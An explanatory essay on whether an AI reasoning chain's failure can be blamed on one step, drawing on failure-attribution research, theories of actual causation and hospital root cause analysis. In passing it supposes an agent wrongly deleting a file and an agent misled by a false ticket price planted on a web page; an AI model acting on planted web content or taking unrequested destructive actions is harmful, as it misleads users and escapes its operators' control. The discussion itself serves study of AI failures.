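# Can an error in an AI system's reasoning be attributed to a single faulty step?

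## What it means to blame one step of a reasoning chain

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often work through a problem in writing before answering it. Researchers call this written working a reasoning chain, or chain of thought. When the answer is wrong, the people who build, train or test the model tend to ask which step went wrong. Trying to identify the responsible step, and sometimes the responsible model when several work together, is called failure attribution. But a failure may not come from a single step, and people do not always mean the same thing by "the faulty step".

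### Chains, trajectories, prefixes and rollouts

Suppose a theatre has 12 rows of 15 seats, 20 seats are out of use, and tickets cost £8. To find how much a full house brings in, a correct chain calculates 12 × 15 = 180, then 180 − 20 = 160, then 160 × £8 = £1,280. Each calculation here is a step, the unit into which someone divides the chain to judge it. The outcome is the final answer, which is right or wrong.

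Real chains are much longer. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods for language models, gives a length of about 500 tokens for a chain that solves a school-level problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. Many models also work as agents, which call tools, read the results and act again. The full record of such a run, including its reasoning, actions, tool results and messages, is called a trajectory, and a step in it is usually one turn. According to Zhang, a trajectory usually has between 10 and over 100 turns. An agent working out the theatre sum might look up the ticket price on a web page and use a calculator for the multiplication, and the trajectory would include both.

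The outcome of an agent's task is often a state of the world rather than a sentence. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

A prefix is the question together with all the steps up to a given point. A model can continue from a prefix many times, and because it picks its words partly at random, each continuation, called a rollout, may end differently. The prefix value is the chance of reaching a correct outcome from that point. If *c* of *n* rollouts do so, the estimated prefix value is *c/n*. For example, if 7 out of 10 rollouts end at the correct answer of £1,280, the estimate is 0.7. Researchers often use few rollouts because each prefix needs its own set. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) used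 five per prefix to measure how much the model's answers varied. Five rollouts would give estimates of the prefix value only in multiples of 0.2.

Rollouts also let researchers experiment on a single step. They keep everything before the step, replace it with a different one, and let the model continue from there. This is easy with arithmetic but may not be with agents because, as Zhang points out, feeding the text of a prefix back to a model does not restore the environment the agent was working in. If the agent deleted a file at turn 5, the file must be restored before rerunning from turn 3.

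### Scoring the answer and scoring the working

An outcome score is given to the whole run, so it can show that something went wrong but not where, whereas process scores are given to each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two as ways of training a grader. To train the process grader, human labellers at OpenAI marked each step of a mathematical solution as positive, negative or neutral. They used neutral for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one or a poor suggestion that was still technically valid. A model that learns to score steps, here from labels like these, is called a process reward model.

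The two kinds of score can differ for the same chain. In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics look for the earliest error in solutions by open models of that year. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained an error on grade-school problems and 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. A correct answer to the harder problems was therefore poor evidence that the reasoning was sound.

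Graders who score each step of a process can mistake an unexpected step for a wrong one. Anthropic advises that grading what an agent produced is often better than grading the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that test designers did not foresee.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

Scoring the steps of a reasoning chain requires first deciding what counts as a step. According to *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping long chains early, the literature has no agreed definition. The most common rule is to split the chain at blank lines, but there are many others. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits after a roughly fixed number of tokens, regardless of content. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) splits before discourse markers, the words that signal a turn in the argument. *StepWiser* (2025) starts a new step when the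 purpose of the reasoning shifts, and *AbductionBench* (2026) follows the model's own numbering if it has any. Lightman and colleagues instead trained their model to write one step per line.

A mishap that Cochran reports shows how much the step count depends on the rule for splitting a chain. His prompt told the models to put each step on its own line, but his software split the chains only at blank lines. The median chain from the model Mistral had 2 steps when split at blank lines and 8 when split at every line. For Qwen, another model, the medians were 7 and 25. On one benchmark, he had to drop 14% of Mistral's chains because they had fewer than two usable steps.

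A language model can divide the chain into steps instead, but *Reasoning Jury* (2026) warns that a model given a long chain places the boundaries differently on different attempts and may alter the text. Zheng and colleagues used a model to even out the steps in their solutions before any human saw them, and it changed the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases. That rate seems tolerable, but their solutions averaged fewer than ten steps, and the warning concerns much longer texts.

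How a chain is divided into steps limits which part can be blamed. If a model writes the theatre sum as a single paragraph and that paragraph counts as one step, only the whole chain can be at fault. A finer division makes the false product one step and the subtraction after it another. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes graders that mark down valid partial steps simply because the boundary fell in an awkward place, so the division can even create a fault. "Step 3 is at fault" is therefore a claim about both the chain and how it was divided. The claim is not arbitrary, since two people who divide the chain differently may still be pointing at the same words.

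### Who wants a single step named

Developers want to identify the faulty step so they can debug the system. An ordinary program usually halts with an error message at the point of failure, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail silently and carry on to a wrong or unsafe result. Someone then has to read the log to find the error. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe the developer's question as which components of the system "require improvement". To build a test for automated methods of answering it, they had three experts label the responsible agent and step in 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. This took the experts about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per run.

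In training, this difficulty is called credit assignment. A model in reinforcement learning often receives one reward at the end, and the simplest methods spread it evenly over everything the model wrote. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Feedback on individual steps is more precise because, as Lightman and colleagues put it, it "specifies the exact location of any errors that occur". However, a score for every step would be enough for training, and might work better than identifying a single faulty step.

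Evaluators also need to check whether the model failed at all. Anthropic's staff read the transcripts of failed tasks to learn whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. One of its models, Claude Opus 4.5, first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. It scored 95% after a researcher found faults in the tasks and the grading, and the team fixed them and ran the model in a less restrictive set-up. Zheng and colleagues have a longer-term reason for locating errors. They expect that people will have to supervise systems whose work they could not easily do themselves, and will need automated help to find the mistakes.

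Accountability is another reason to look for a single faulty step, because naming one makes an incident report simpler. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign clear responsibility for oversight within the organisation, and must track and document serious incidents promptly. But documenting an incident does not require finding one step that caused it, and the responsibilities belong to people and organisations, not to steps in a trajectory.

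### Four claims in one

Someone who blames a failure on one step makes four claims: that a faulty step exists, that it is the only one, that someone can find it, and that naming it is useful. Any of these can be false while others are true.

Whether a faulty step exists depends partly on what "faulty" means. The faulty step could be the earliest one that is false or does not follow from what precedes it, one whose correction would have turned the run into a success, the latest one at which a different choice could still have saved the run, or the one at which the chance of success fell furthest. These can be different steps of the same run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) marks the earliest harmful deviation in each failed run and compares it with the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. The two are not expected to coincide, because "they answer different questions".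 A run may also have no faulty step in any of these senses, because the fault lies in the grader, as it partly did with CORE-Bench, or in something the agent failed to do. To cover such omissions, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) list "missing action" as a possible cause in *SIRCA*, a method for tracing agents' errors from users' complaints.

Much recent work assumes that a failure has a single faulty step. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, write that a run may have hundreds of steps "while only one early decision introduces the error" behind the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prompts a language model to identify "the SINGLE critical step". Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *ReCast*. They call the root-cause step "unique by definition" because they define it as the earliest step whose correction would have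 rescued the run. If any such steps exist, exactly one is the earliest, so the uniqueness comes from the definition. It would hold even if a run contained five separate errors and correcting any one of them would have rescued it. Jin and colleagues say that the remaining steps may also contain errors. *HPFA* (2026) adopts much the same convention for reasoning chains and treats later repairable steps as consequences of the first, though they may not be.

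Some researchers no longer assume that a single step is at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) defines the target as a set of steps, on the grounds that changing one step at a time cannot capture errors that several steps contribute to jointly. Jiang and colleagues likewise mark one or more root causes in each run of their own data. They had to adapt their method's output to a single step to test it on the runs that Zhang and colleagues had annotated.

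A step can be the sole cause of a failure and still be hard to find, because its consequences tend to be more noticeable than the step itself. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues show a run in which a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the later steps on recovery attempts that also went wrong. Someone who looks for the most visible trouble will blame one of those later steps. Researchers check every automated method against step labels from experts, which Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call "costly and often ambiguous". If the labels are ambiguous, the reason may be that the failure has no single faulty step, rather than that the step is hard to find.

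The usefulness of an attribution depends on what someone does with it. A developer may have nothing to change even when the attribution is correct, for example when the step was a random slip that the model seldom makes. An attribution that misses some of the faulty steps may still be enough if correcting the named step prevents the failure and the other faulty steps do no harm without it.

### The theatre sum in four versions

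The theatre sum is small enough that we can test these claims on it by hand. It has four versions, and in the first three a full house brings in £1,280.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 12 × 15 = 170 | 12 × 15 = 170 | 12 × 15 = 170 | 12 × 15 = 180 |
| Step 2 | 170 − 20 = 150 | 170 − 20 = 150 | 170 − 10 = 160 | 180 − 20 = 160 |
| Step 3 | 150 × £8 = £1,200 | 150 × £9 = £1,350 | 160 × £8 = £1,280 | 160 × £8 = £1,280 |
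| Check | Step 4 passes step 1 | None | None | None |
| Answer given | £1,200 | £1,350 | £1,280 | £1,280 |
| Correct answer | £1,280 | £1,280 | £1,280 | £1,180 |

In version A, the model makes an error in the first multiplication, in step 1. It checks step 1 in step 4 but misses the error, then gives the answer £1,200 in step 5. In this version, the model has a 0.3 probability of making the error, and the check has an independent 0.3 probability of missing an error. Everything else the model does is reliable.

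Version B has the same slip and no check, and the model also misreads the ticket price as £9. Version C has the slip too, but the model then subtracts 10 seats when it should subtract 20, and gets the right answer.

In Version D, the problem also requires subtracting a £100 hall fee from the takings. The model multiplies correctly, subtracts the right number of seats and uses the right price. Its closing statement that ticket sales come to £1,280 is true, but it doesn't mention the fee in any step.

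## Necessary, sufficient and joint causes

Versions A, B and C of the theatre sum each contain the slip in step 1 and a second error: the failed check in A, the misread price in B and the wrong subtraction in C. Suppose we correct the errors one at a time and let the later steps follow from the corrected figure. The answers are then:

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither error corrected | £1,200 | £1,350 | £1,280 |
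| Only the first corrected | £1,280 | £1,440 | £1,360 |
| Only the second corrected | £1,280 | £1,200 | £1,200 |
| Both corrected | £1,280 | £1,280 | £1,280 |

Correcting a single error rescues the answer only in version A, and there either correction will do.

### The but-for test

Which error made a run fail is a question about actual causation, the causation of one particular event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts this with general claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. The usual starting point, in law as well as philosophy, is the but-for test. Under this test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. David Hume wrote, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed" (quoted by Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026) in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic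 Domains*).

Both errors in version A pass the but-for test. The answer would have been right if the model had multiplied correctly or if the check had caught the slip. The failure needed both errors, so they are joint causes. Halpern's equivalent is a forest that burns down only if lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. The but-for test gives no reason to prefer one error over the other as the cause.

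Steps that contain no error can also pass the but-for test. Step 2 of version A correctly subtracts 20 from 170 to get 150, but if the model had written 160 there, the answer would have been right. The 150 is therefore a but-for cause of the failure, although it is wrong only because of step 1. Khan and colleagues give a starker example, in which a power plant's cooling system fails, someone repairs it, and it fails again. In the logical framework they build on, the repair is an indirect cause of the final failure, because a system that is already broken cannot fail. Anyone who blames a step therefore has to show both that it helped to cause the failure and that it was a mistake.

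The number of steps that pass also depends on which replacements the tester allows. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding the responsible steps in an agent's run, cites Halpern and Judea Pearl's work on causation but applies something close to the plain but-for test. A language model proposes several minimal corrections to a step, and the system reruns everything after it. The step scores 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. If a correction to step 2 restored the 180, step 2 would get the same score as step 1.

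### When either error would have been enough

The but-for test fails in Version B. Correcting only the slip would still give a wrong answer (£1,440), as would correcting only the misread price (£1,200), so neither error is a but-for cause. But each was enough to make the answer wrong, and it would be strange to conclude that nothing did. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* with two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest when one match would have started the fire.

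A method like CausalFlow may give an answer here that depends on chance. If the model misreads the price again on the rerun, correcting step 1 does not help, so the step scores 0. If the model happens to read the price correctly, step 1 scores 1 and seems to be the whole explanation.

Lawyers have the same difficulty when two hunters independently shoot a third person at the same moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls it intuitively clear that each is responsible for the death, though neither seems to be responsible under the but-for test.

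The result also depends on how we describe the failure. If we ask why the model answered £1,350, and not just why it answered wrongly, both errors in version B become but-for causes, because removing either one changes the figure. Someone debugging the chain can reasonably ask why the model gave that figure, while an evaluator who only marks answers right or wrong is asking why the answer was wrong.

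The but-for test also fails in cases of preemption, where one cause produces an effect before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so by this test her throw was not a cause, even though her rock broke the bottle. Something similar could happen in an agent's run. If the agent wrongly deletes a file at turn 5, and a clean-up script would have deleted it at turn 8 anyway, a rerun without the agent's deletion still fails, even though that deletion destroyed the file in the original run.

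### Mackie's house fire

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, asked what experts mean when they say that a short-circuit caused a house fire. They know that the short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. They also know that it was not sufficient, since the fire needed inflammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. Together these conditions were sufficient, and the others would not have produced the fire without the short-circuit. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition: an *i*nsufficient but *n*ecessary part of a condition that is *u*nnecessary but *s*ufficient.

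A factor *F* is an INUS condition of a result *R* if, for some *X* and *Y*, "(*F* and *X*) or *Y*" is necessary and sufficient for *R*, while neither *F* nor *X* is sufficient alone. *X* stands for whatever must accompany *F*, and *Y* for all the other ways *R* can come about. According to Mackie, when we say that *F* caused *R* on some occasion, we often also imply that *F* and *X* were present and *Y* was absent. Since *X* can include absences, such as the missing sprinkler, the account can cover omissions like the forgotten hall fee in version D.

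In version A, either the slip or the failed check can be *F*, and the other is *X*. Whether there is any *Y* depends on what Mackie calls the causal field, the range of cases within which we are looking for a difference. If the field is language models in general, a misread price is another way to get the sum wrong, so it belongs in *Y*. If the field is this one model, whose other steps are all reliable, there is no *Y*, and each error is necessary for a wrong answer. Mackie says that such a factor is "at least" an INUS condition.

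In version B, each error occurs alongside another that was also sufficient, so the requirement that *Y* be absent is not met. Mackie compares such cases to a man shot by a firing squad when two bullets pass through his heart at once. We would hesitate to say of either bullet that it caused his death, and Mackie considers his account better for reflecting this hesitation.

A court, however, has to decide about each huntsman separately, so some legal theorists use the NESS test, under which a factor counts as a cause if it was a *n*ecessary *e*lement of a *s*ufficient *s*et of conditions. Both errors in version B pass, because the misread price and the slip each lead to a wrong answer with or without the other.

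Mackie also describes a case in which two sufficient factors share a cause. A cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured during a match. He cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either would have lost the team the match, but we can still say that the injury caused the defeat. Similarly, if one garbled line in a question caused a model to make two later errors, correcting only one of them might still leave the answer wrong, while repairing the line would fix both.

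### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl describe a situation as a set of variables linked by equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others. An investigator can override an equation by setting its variable by hand, which is how the theory represents "what if". They published their first definition of an actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern's version of 2015 is simpler than either. In a model *M* with background circumstances *u*, the fact that *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome φ if:

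1. *X* = *x* and φ both actually happened.
2. There is a set of variables *W*, whose actual values are *w*, and an alternative value *x′*, such that (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ. In words, φ would not have happened if *X* had been *x′* while everything in *W* stayed as it actually was.
3. *X* is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions. (*X* may be several variables taken together.)

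If *W* is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is an actual cause. Freezing *W* handles preemption. Halpern adds variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. We hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit it and suppose that Suzy had not thrown. Then no rock hits the bottle and it stays whole, so her throw is a cause. No choice of frozen facts makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does. In the case of the deleted file, if we freeze the fact that the clean-up script deleted nothing, the agent's deletion at turn 5 is a cause.

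Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, apply this definition to an imaginary bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. The bank refuses a loan to Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still refused her. If her credit had been good, the bank would have rejected her anyway without checking it. By the but-for test, neither her sex nor her credit was a cause. But Alice did not fail a credit check, and if we hold that fact fixed, she would have received the loan had she been a man. The definition therefore identifies her sex as the cause, as most people would.

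To apply it to the theatre sum, let *S* = 1 if the model makes the slip and *E* = 1 if the answer is wrong. In version A, let *K* = 1 if the check fails to catch a slip, so that *E* = min(*S*, *K*). Setting either *S* or *K* to 0 makes *E* = 0, so each error is a cause. In version B, let *P* = 1 if the model misreads the price, so that *E* = max(*S*, *P*). Here *E* changes only if we set both *S* and *P* to 0. Under the 2015 definition, the pair of errors is the cause, and each error is only part of it. Under the two older definitions, each error is a cause in its own right, because the investigator can assume the other did not happen. Halpern sees an advantage in each approach. The older definitions treat each error as a full cause, whereas the newer one distinguishes failures that needed both factors from failures that needed only one.

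The freedom of the older definitions allowed irrelevant events to qualify as causes. In one counterexample, a man loads a gun that nobody fires, while someone else loads and fires another gun and kills a prisoner. Under the 2001 definition, loading the unfired gun was a cause of the death. Reasoning chains can also contain irrelevant steps, such as a wrong calculation whose result the model never uses.

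There is still no agreed definition of actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes Halpern and Pearl's definitions as by far the most influential, but it mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account and arrives at twelve formal definitions of its own. Halpern says he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one. Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model of the overdetermined forest fire has extra variables that record how the fire came about, the match and the lightning each become full causes, even under the 2015 definition.

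Urbaniak and colleagues add that the existing formal theories classify factors as causes or non-causes, without degrees, that they need too much computation for anything beyond toy examples, and that their inventors developed them mainly for deterministic models. The last point matters for language models. The check in version A had a 0.7 chance of catching the slip, so there is no single fact about what would have happened if we reran the chain from step 4.

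Elimelech and colleagues work in the opposite direction, looking for sufficient causes. To explain why a simulated self-driving car crashed, they start from a track with no obstacles and look for a smallest set of obstacles sufficient to reproduce the crash. The equivalent for the theatre sum is to start from a chain with no errors and put the errors back in. In version A, the answer stays right until both errors are back. In version B, either error alone makes the answer wrong, so there are two equally small explanations, and a method that reports only one of them will be misleading.

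### Two errors that cancel

Version C ends with the right answer, so an outcome score doesn't reveal its two errors. But if we correct only the slip, the answer becomes £1,360, and if we correct only the subtraction, it becomes £1,200. Each error is therefore a but-for cause of the correct answer, and someone who corrects only the first wrong step will make the final answer wrong.

The errors still matter, because they offset each other only by luck, and the same reasoning would probably give a wrong total for a theatre with different numbers. A grader who marks each step as true or false will find both errors, but a causal analysis of the outcome will not identify them as faults, because the outcome was correct.

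### Calling one condition "the" cause

All these accounts allow a failure to have more than one cause, but people who investigate failures usually name one and treat the rest as background. Philosophers call this causal selection, and many of them have criticized it. John Stuart Mill wrote that "the real cause, is the whole of these antecedents", and David Lewis called the practice "invidious discrimination". Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) quote both in *Cause and Norm* but defend causal selection.

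H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had already looked for rules behind the practice in a book on causation in the law. They found two main ones, as Summers (2018) explains in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*. The first is that people pick out what is abnormal. People don't say that oxygen caused a house fire, but they might if the fire broke out in a laboratory that normally excluded oxygen. An omission can also be the cause if it departs from what normally happens, as when someone drives in the dark without lights. The second rule is that people pick out free and deliberate human acts, even when such an act was quite likely. If someone planted a false ticket price on a web page to mislead an agent, that act would be the cause under this rule, although the agent's decision to trust the page was also needed. It is doubtful whether any step a language model takes is free and deliberate in the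 same sense, so it is mostly the first rule that applies within a trajectory.

Hitchcock and Knobe report experiments on how much norms affect causal judgements. In one story, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist needs to write down a message but has no pens left. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that each person had caused the problem. The average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant, although each had taken one pen.

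People may just have been blaming the professor, so a study of 3,422 people included a story about a machine to test this. The machine short-circuits if its black and red wires touch the battery at the same time, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Nobody can seriously blame a wire, but people still agreed more that the red wire caused the short circuit (4.9 on average) than that the black wire did (2.7). The 327 philosophers in the sample showed the same pattern.

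Automated methods also have to select among causes. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the decisive error in an agent's run, has a language model judge whether correcting each suspect step would have turned the failure into a success. When several steps qualify, the model compares how directly each one explains the failure and how good the evidence is. In one example, the agent retrieved a table containing the entry it needed but left that entry out of its comparison. A graph of how the failure spread links steps 12, 16 and 19, and the method selects step 16, which matches the benchmark's label. Directness is a rule for choosing among steps that have already passed the but-for test, not part of the test itself.

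### Whether the choice is arbitrary

The case against selection can be set out as an argument:

1. A failure usually depends on several conditions.
2. The causal structure often treats these conditions alike. In version A, removing either error would have prevented the failure.
3. Where the structure treats them alike, whatever singles one out must come from somewhere else.
4. What people use to single one out, such as what they regard as normal or which cases they have in mind for comparison, varies with the person asking.
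5. So to call one condition "the" cause is to report the interests of the person asking, and not the causal structure.

Mackie's idea of a causal field supports the fourth premise. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man has developed skin cancer now and not earlier, but it cannot explain why he developed it when other exposed men did not. In version A, which cause stands out also depends on the comparison. The failed check stands out when we compare the run with others in which the model made the slip, and the slip stands out when we compare it with runs in which the check would have missed a slip but the model made none.

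The second premise is not always true, because choosing Suzy's throw over Billy's as the cause reflects a difference in the causal structure. But for joint causes the argument seems sound to me, because nothing in the structure makes one of them "the" cause.

The choice is still not arbitrary, because once someone has fixed the comparison, there is a right answer about what made the difference. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that the ordinary habit of picking abnormal factors is useful because it tends to direct people to good places to intervene, though they do not claim that it always picks out the best one. A student who fails a test could truthfully say that she would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher, but she will learn more from thinking that she should have drunk less the night before. Correcting an abnormal factor is also more likely to work in other cases, and less likely to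 disrupt parts of a system whose designers assumed that everything else would work normally.

In version A it picks out neither step. The slip and the missed check each have a probability of 0.3, so they are equally unusual, and in each case the step failed to do what it was meant to do. Together they produce a wrong answer in 9% of runs, and halving either probability would reduce that to 4.5%. The choice then depends on how hard each repair would be and what else it would improve. A better check might catch slips in other sums, while better multiplication would help in places where there is no check. A developer who can change only the check has good reason to call its failure the cause, and a colleague who trains the model's arithmetic has equally good reason to name the slip, even though they agree about what happened in the run.

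## Root causes and multi-causal accidents in patient safety

Hospitals have had to choose between the causes of a failure for much longer than language model developers have. When a patient comes to harm, several people and pieces of equipment have usually played a part, and someone has to decide what to change. Health services around the world have relied on root cause analysis, a family of methods for investigating why an incident occurred and how to prevent another. Some critics deny that accidents have root causes, while others accept the aim of finding them but object to how hospitals do it.

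### How a hospital investigates an incident

Hospitals reviewed incidents before they adopted root cause analysis, but not very systematically. *Identification and Analysis of Incidents in Complex, Medical Environments* describes local committees that met regularly to discuss injuries from treatment and followed their own conventions, without formally analysing the causes. From the late 1990s, the patient safety movement borrowed ideas, including root cause analysis, from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017, *The problem with root cause analysis*). By 2018, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, had required root cause analysis for the most serious incidents for more than 15 years (Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018, *Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong*).

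The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) recommends that a hospital start a review within 72 hours of recognising that it needs one, with a team of four to six people. Some of them should know the process that went wrong, and at least one should not. The team should interview the staff and the patient involved in the incident but not include them as members, partly because they might steer it away from their own role.

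The team draws a timeline and marks the gaps in it. It visits the site, examines the equipment and reads the relevant policies and records. It then compares what happened with what should have happened and asks why each difference arose. It uses the answers to write statements about contributing factors, each supported by evidence, and proposes actions. This should take 30 to 45 days. Afterwards, one named person takes responsibility for each action, and the hospital measures whether the action worked.

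### Asking why five times

Many teams look for the root cause by asking "why?" five times, a technique from Toyota's factories. Card, in *The problem with '5 whys'*, applies it to an incident in which a patient receives someone else's medicine. Nobody checked the patient's wristband, because the patient didn't have one. The wristband was missing because the ward's printer was broken, the printer was broken because a label had jammed, and the label had jammed because the printer was badly designed. A team using the technique would therefore name the printer's design as the root cause.

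Another team could begin with the missing wristband, skip the question of why nobody checked it, and ask more questions about the printer. The hospital had bought an unreliable printer because it had a poor process for buying "non-clinical" equipment, which it did not regard as critical to safety. A third team could start from the fact that two patients with similar names shared a room. There were too few nurses to move the beds because a norovirus outbreak had made nurses ill. The outbreak occurred because staff had neglected infection control, and they had neglected it because the ward's culture was to get the job done. All three explanations fit the same incident. Card's full diagram of it has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors, so a team that finds only one or two root causes has identified less than 3% of them.

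The same thing happens with version A of the theatre sum. The model answered £1,200 because it multiplied 150 by £8. It had 150 because it subtracted 20 from 170, and it had 170 because it multiplied 12 by 15 incorrectly. This line of questions ends at step 1 and misses the failed check in step 4, because the check contributed no number to the answer. Someone who began by asking why the model didn't catch its mistake would have ended at the check.

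Card also objects to the assumption that the fifth answer is the best place to intervene. If nurses could not give a medicine without first scanning the wristband, the broken printer and its causes would no longer matter for this kind of incident. Changing the ward's culture would be harder but would improve much else. Even a correct line of causes can lead to a poor remedy. In the best-known teaching example, the lights at a monument in Washington attracted midges, which led to damaging cleaning. Turning the lights on an hour later cut the number of midges by about 85%, but tourists who had driven hundreds of miles to take photographs complained, and the change was reversed.

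### The wrong lens

Peerally and colleagues describe a real case from a large hospital, where an experienced surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. Staff noticed the error soon afterwards, and the patient had a second, successful operation. The root cause analysis found that there had been two lenses in the operating room, the correct one brought by the surgeon and the wrong one brought by an assistant, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol that stressed the surgeon's individual responsibility for selecting the lens, ran a training programme, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital selected the wrong lens and implanted it in a different patient.

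Peerally and colleagues first criticize root cause analysis for its name, which implies that an investigation can find a single cause or a small number of causes. But the investigators in the lens case named two causes. Their remedies look weaker than their analysis. The National Patient Safety Foundation ranks remedies by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Tubing that fits only the correct socket is a strong remedy, a checklist is an intermediate one, and training, warnings, new policies and double checks are weak. By that ranking, the hospital's protocol, training and poster were all weak. Still, we can't tell from one recurrence whether they reduced the risk unless we also know how many cataract operations the hospital performed before and after introducing them.

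Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) found the same pattern of remedies in a larger study, *Our first review*, which examined all 214 reports of root cause analyses of serious incidents in Hong Kong's public hospitals over two years. The reports contained 504 root causes, an average of 2.4 per report, so the teams usually found more than one. However, 46% of the causes concerned staff behaviour, such as a lapse of concentration. Many reports said that someone had violated a policy when the person had only forgotten a step. Of the 760 recommendations, 2% were strong, 15% medium and 82% weak, and 61% were for training and education.

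These ratings describe the type of remedy, not its results. Peerally and Dixon-Woods point out that nobody has properly evaluated such rankings in health care. They also cite a study of 302 root cause analyses over eight years, in which similar incidents recurred after hospitals carried out the recommendations. That is discouraging, although it doesn't show how many incidents there would have been without the recommended changes.

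Some other problems concern power and expertise. In a case that Peerally and Dixon-Woods discuss, an anaesthesiologist gave a transplant patient 30,000 units of a blood thinner when the surgeon had asked for 3,000. The patient bled so badly that he lost the new kidney. The surgeon, who was furious and influential, complained to the hospital's leaders, and they dismissed the anaesthesiologist. The root cause analysis then dealt only with him, and the hospital did nothing to prevent similar errors. Investigators usually work at the hospital where the incident happened, and Peerally and colleagues say they may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience". Many problems are also outside the hospital's control, such as those at the companies that supply its drugs and equipment. Estimates of the share of recommended actions that hospitals carry out range from 45% to 70%.

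Peerally and colleagues nevertheless call root cause analysis a promising approach. They want professional investigators, a larger role for patients and relatives, better-designed remedies and more analysis across multiple incidents. A hospital could adopt any of these proposals and still look for causes.

### Cook's argument against root causes

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook, a doctor at the University of Chicago, makes the more basic objection that no one can isolate a root cause for an accident in a complex system, whether in a hospital, transport or power generation. These systems are dangerous, so people build many layers of defence into them, and a single fault seldom gets through. An accident happens when several small faults combine. Each is necessary, but only the combination is sufficient. Cook concludes that people who name a root cause are meeting a social need to blame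 something specific.

Cook's premises describe version A well and are close to Mackie's account of the house fire. But if each fault was necessary, each was a but-for cause, and repairing any one would have prevented this accident. The premises therefore show that no fault acted alone, but not that there was no root cause.

Whether the stronger conclusion follows depends on what "root cause" means. If it means a fault that was enough by itself to cause the accident, Cook is right that there was none. If it means an earlier condition that caused the other faults, there may well be one. A shortage of nurses, for example, could lead both to a mistake in preparing a drug and to a missed check. If it means the best place to intervene, the argument doesn't rule one out, because equally necessary faults may differ greatly in how hard they are to fix.

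The premise that each fault is necessary can also be false, as it is in version B, where either error was enough.

Cook's practical warning is more convincing. He argues that remedies aimed at the last event before an accident do little good, because a system's faults keep changing and the same combination is unlikely to recur. The lens case fits this fairly well. An assistant brought the wrong lens the first time, but the second error was the surgeon's own choice, which a rule making surgeons responsible for choosing the lens did not prevent.

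### What counts as a cause in each accident model

Safety researchers have developed several general models of how accidents happen. In *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, Wong and Pawlicki (2025) argue that a model's assumptions shape the investigation and therefore its results.

In the 1930s, Heinrich compared an accident to five falling dominoes. A person's social environment leads to a personal fault, such as forgetfulness. That fault leads to an unsafe act or condition, then the accident, then the injury. Removing any domino stops the sequence, so each is a cause. All except the first mainly concern the individual.

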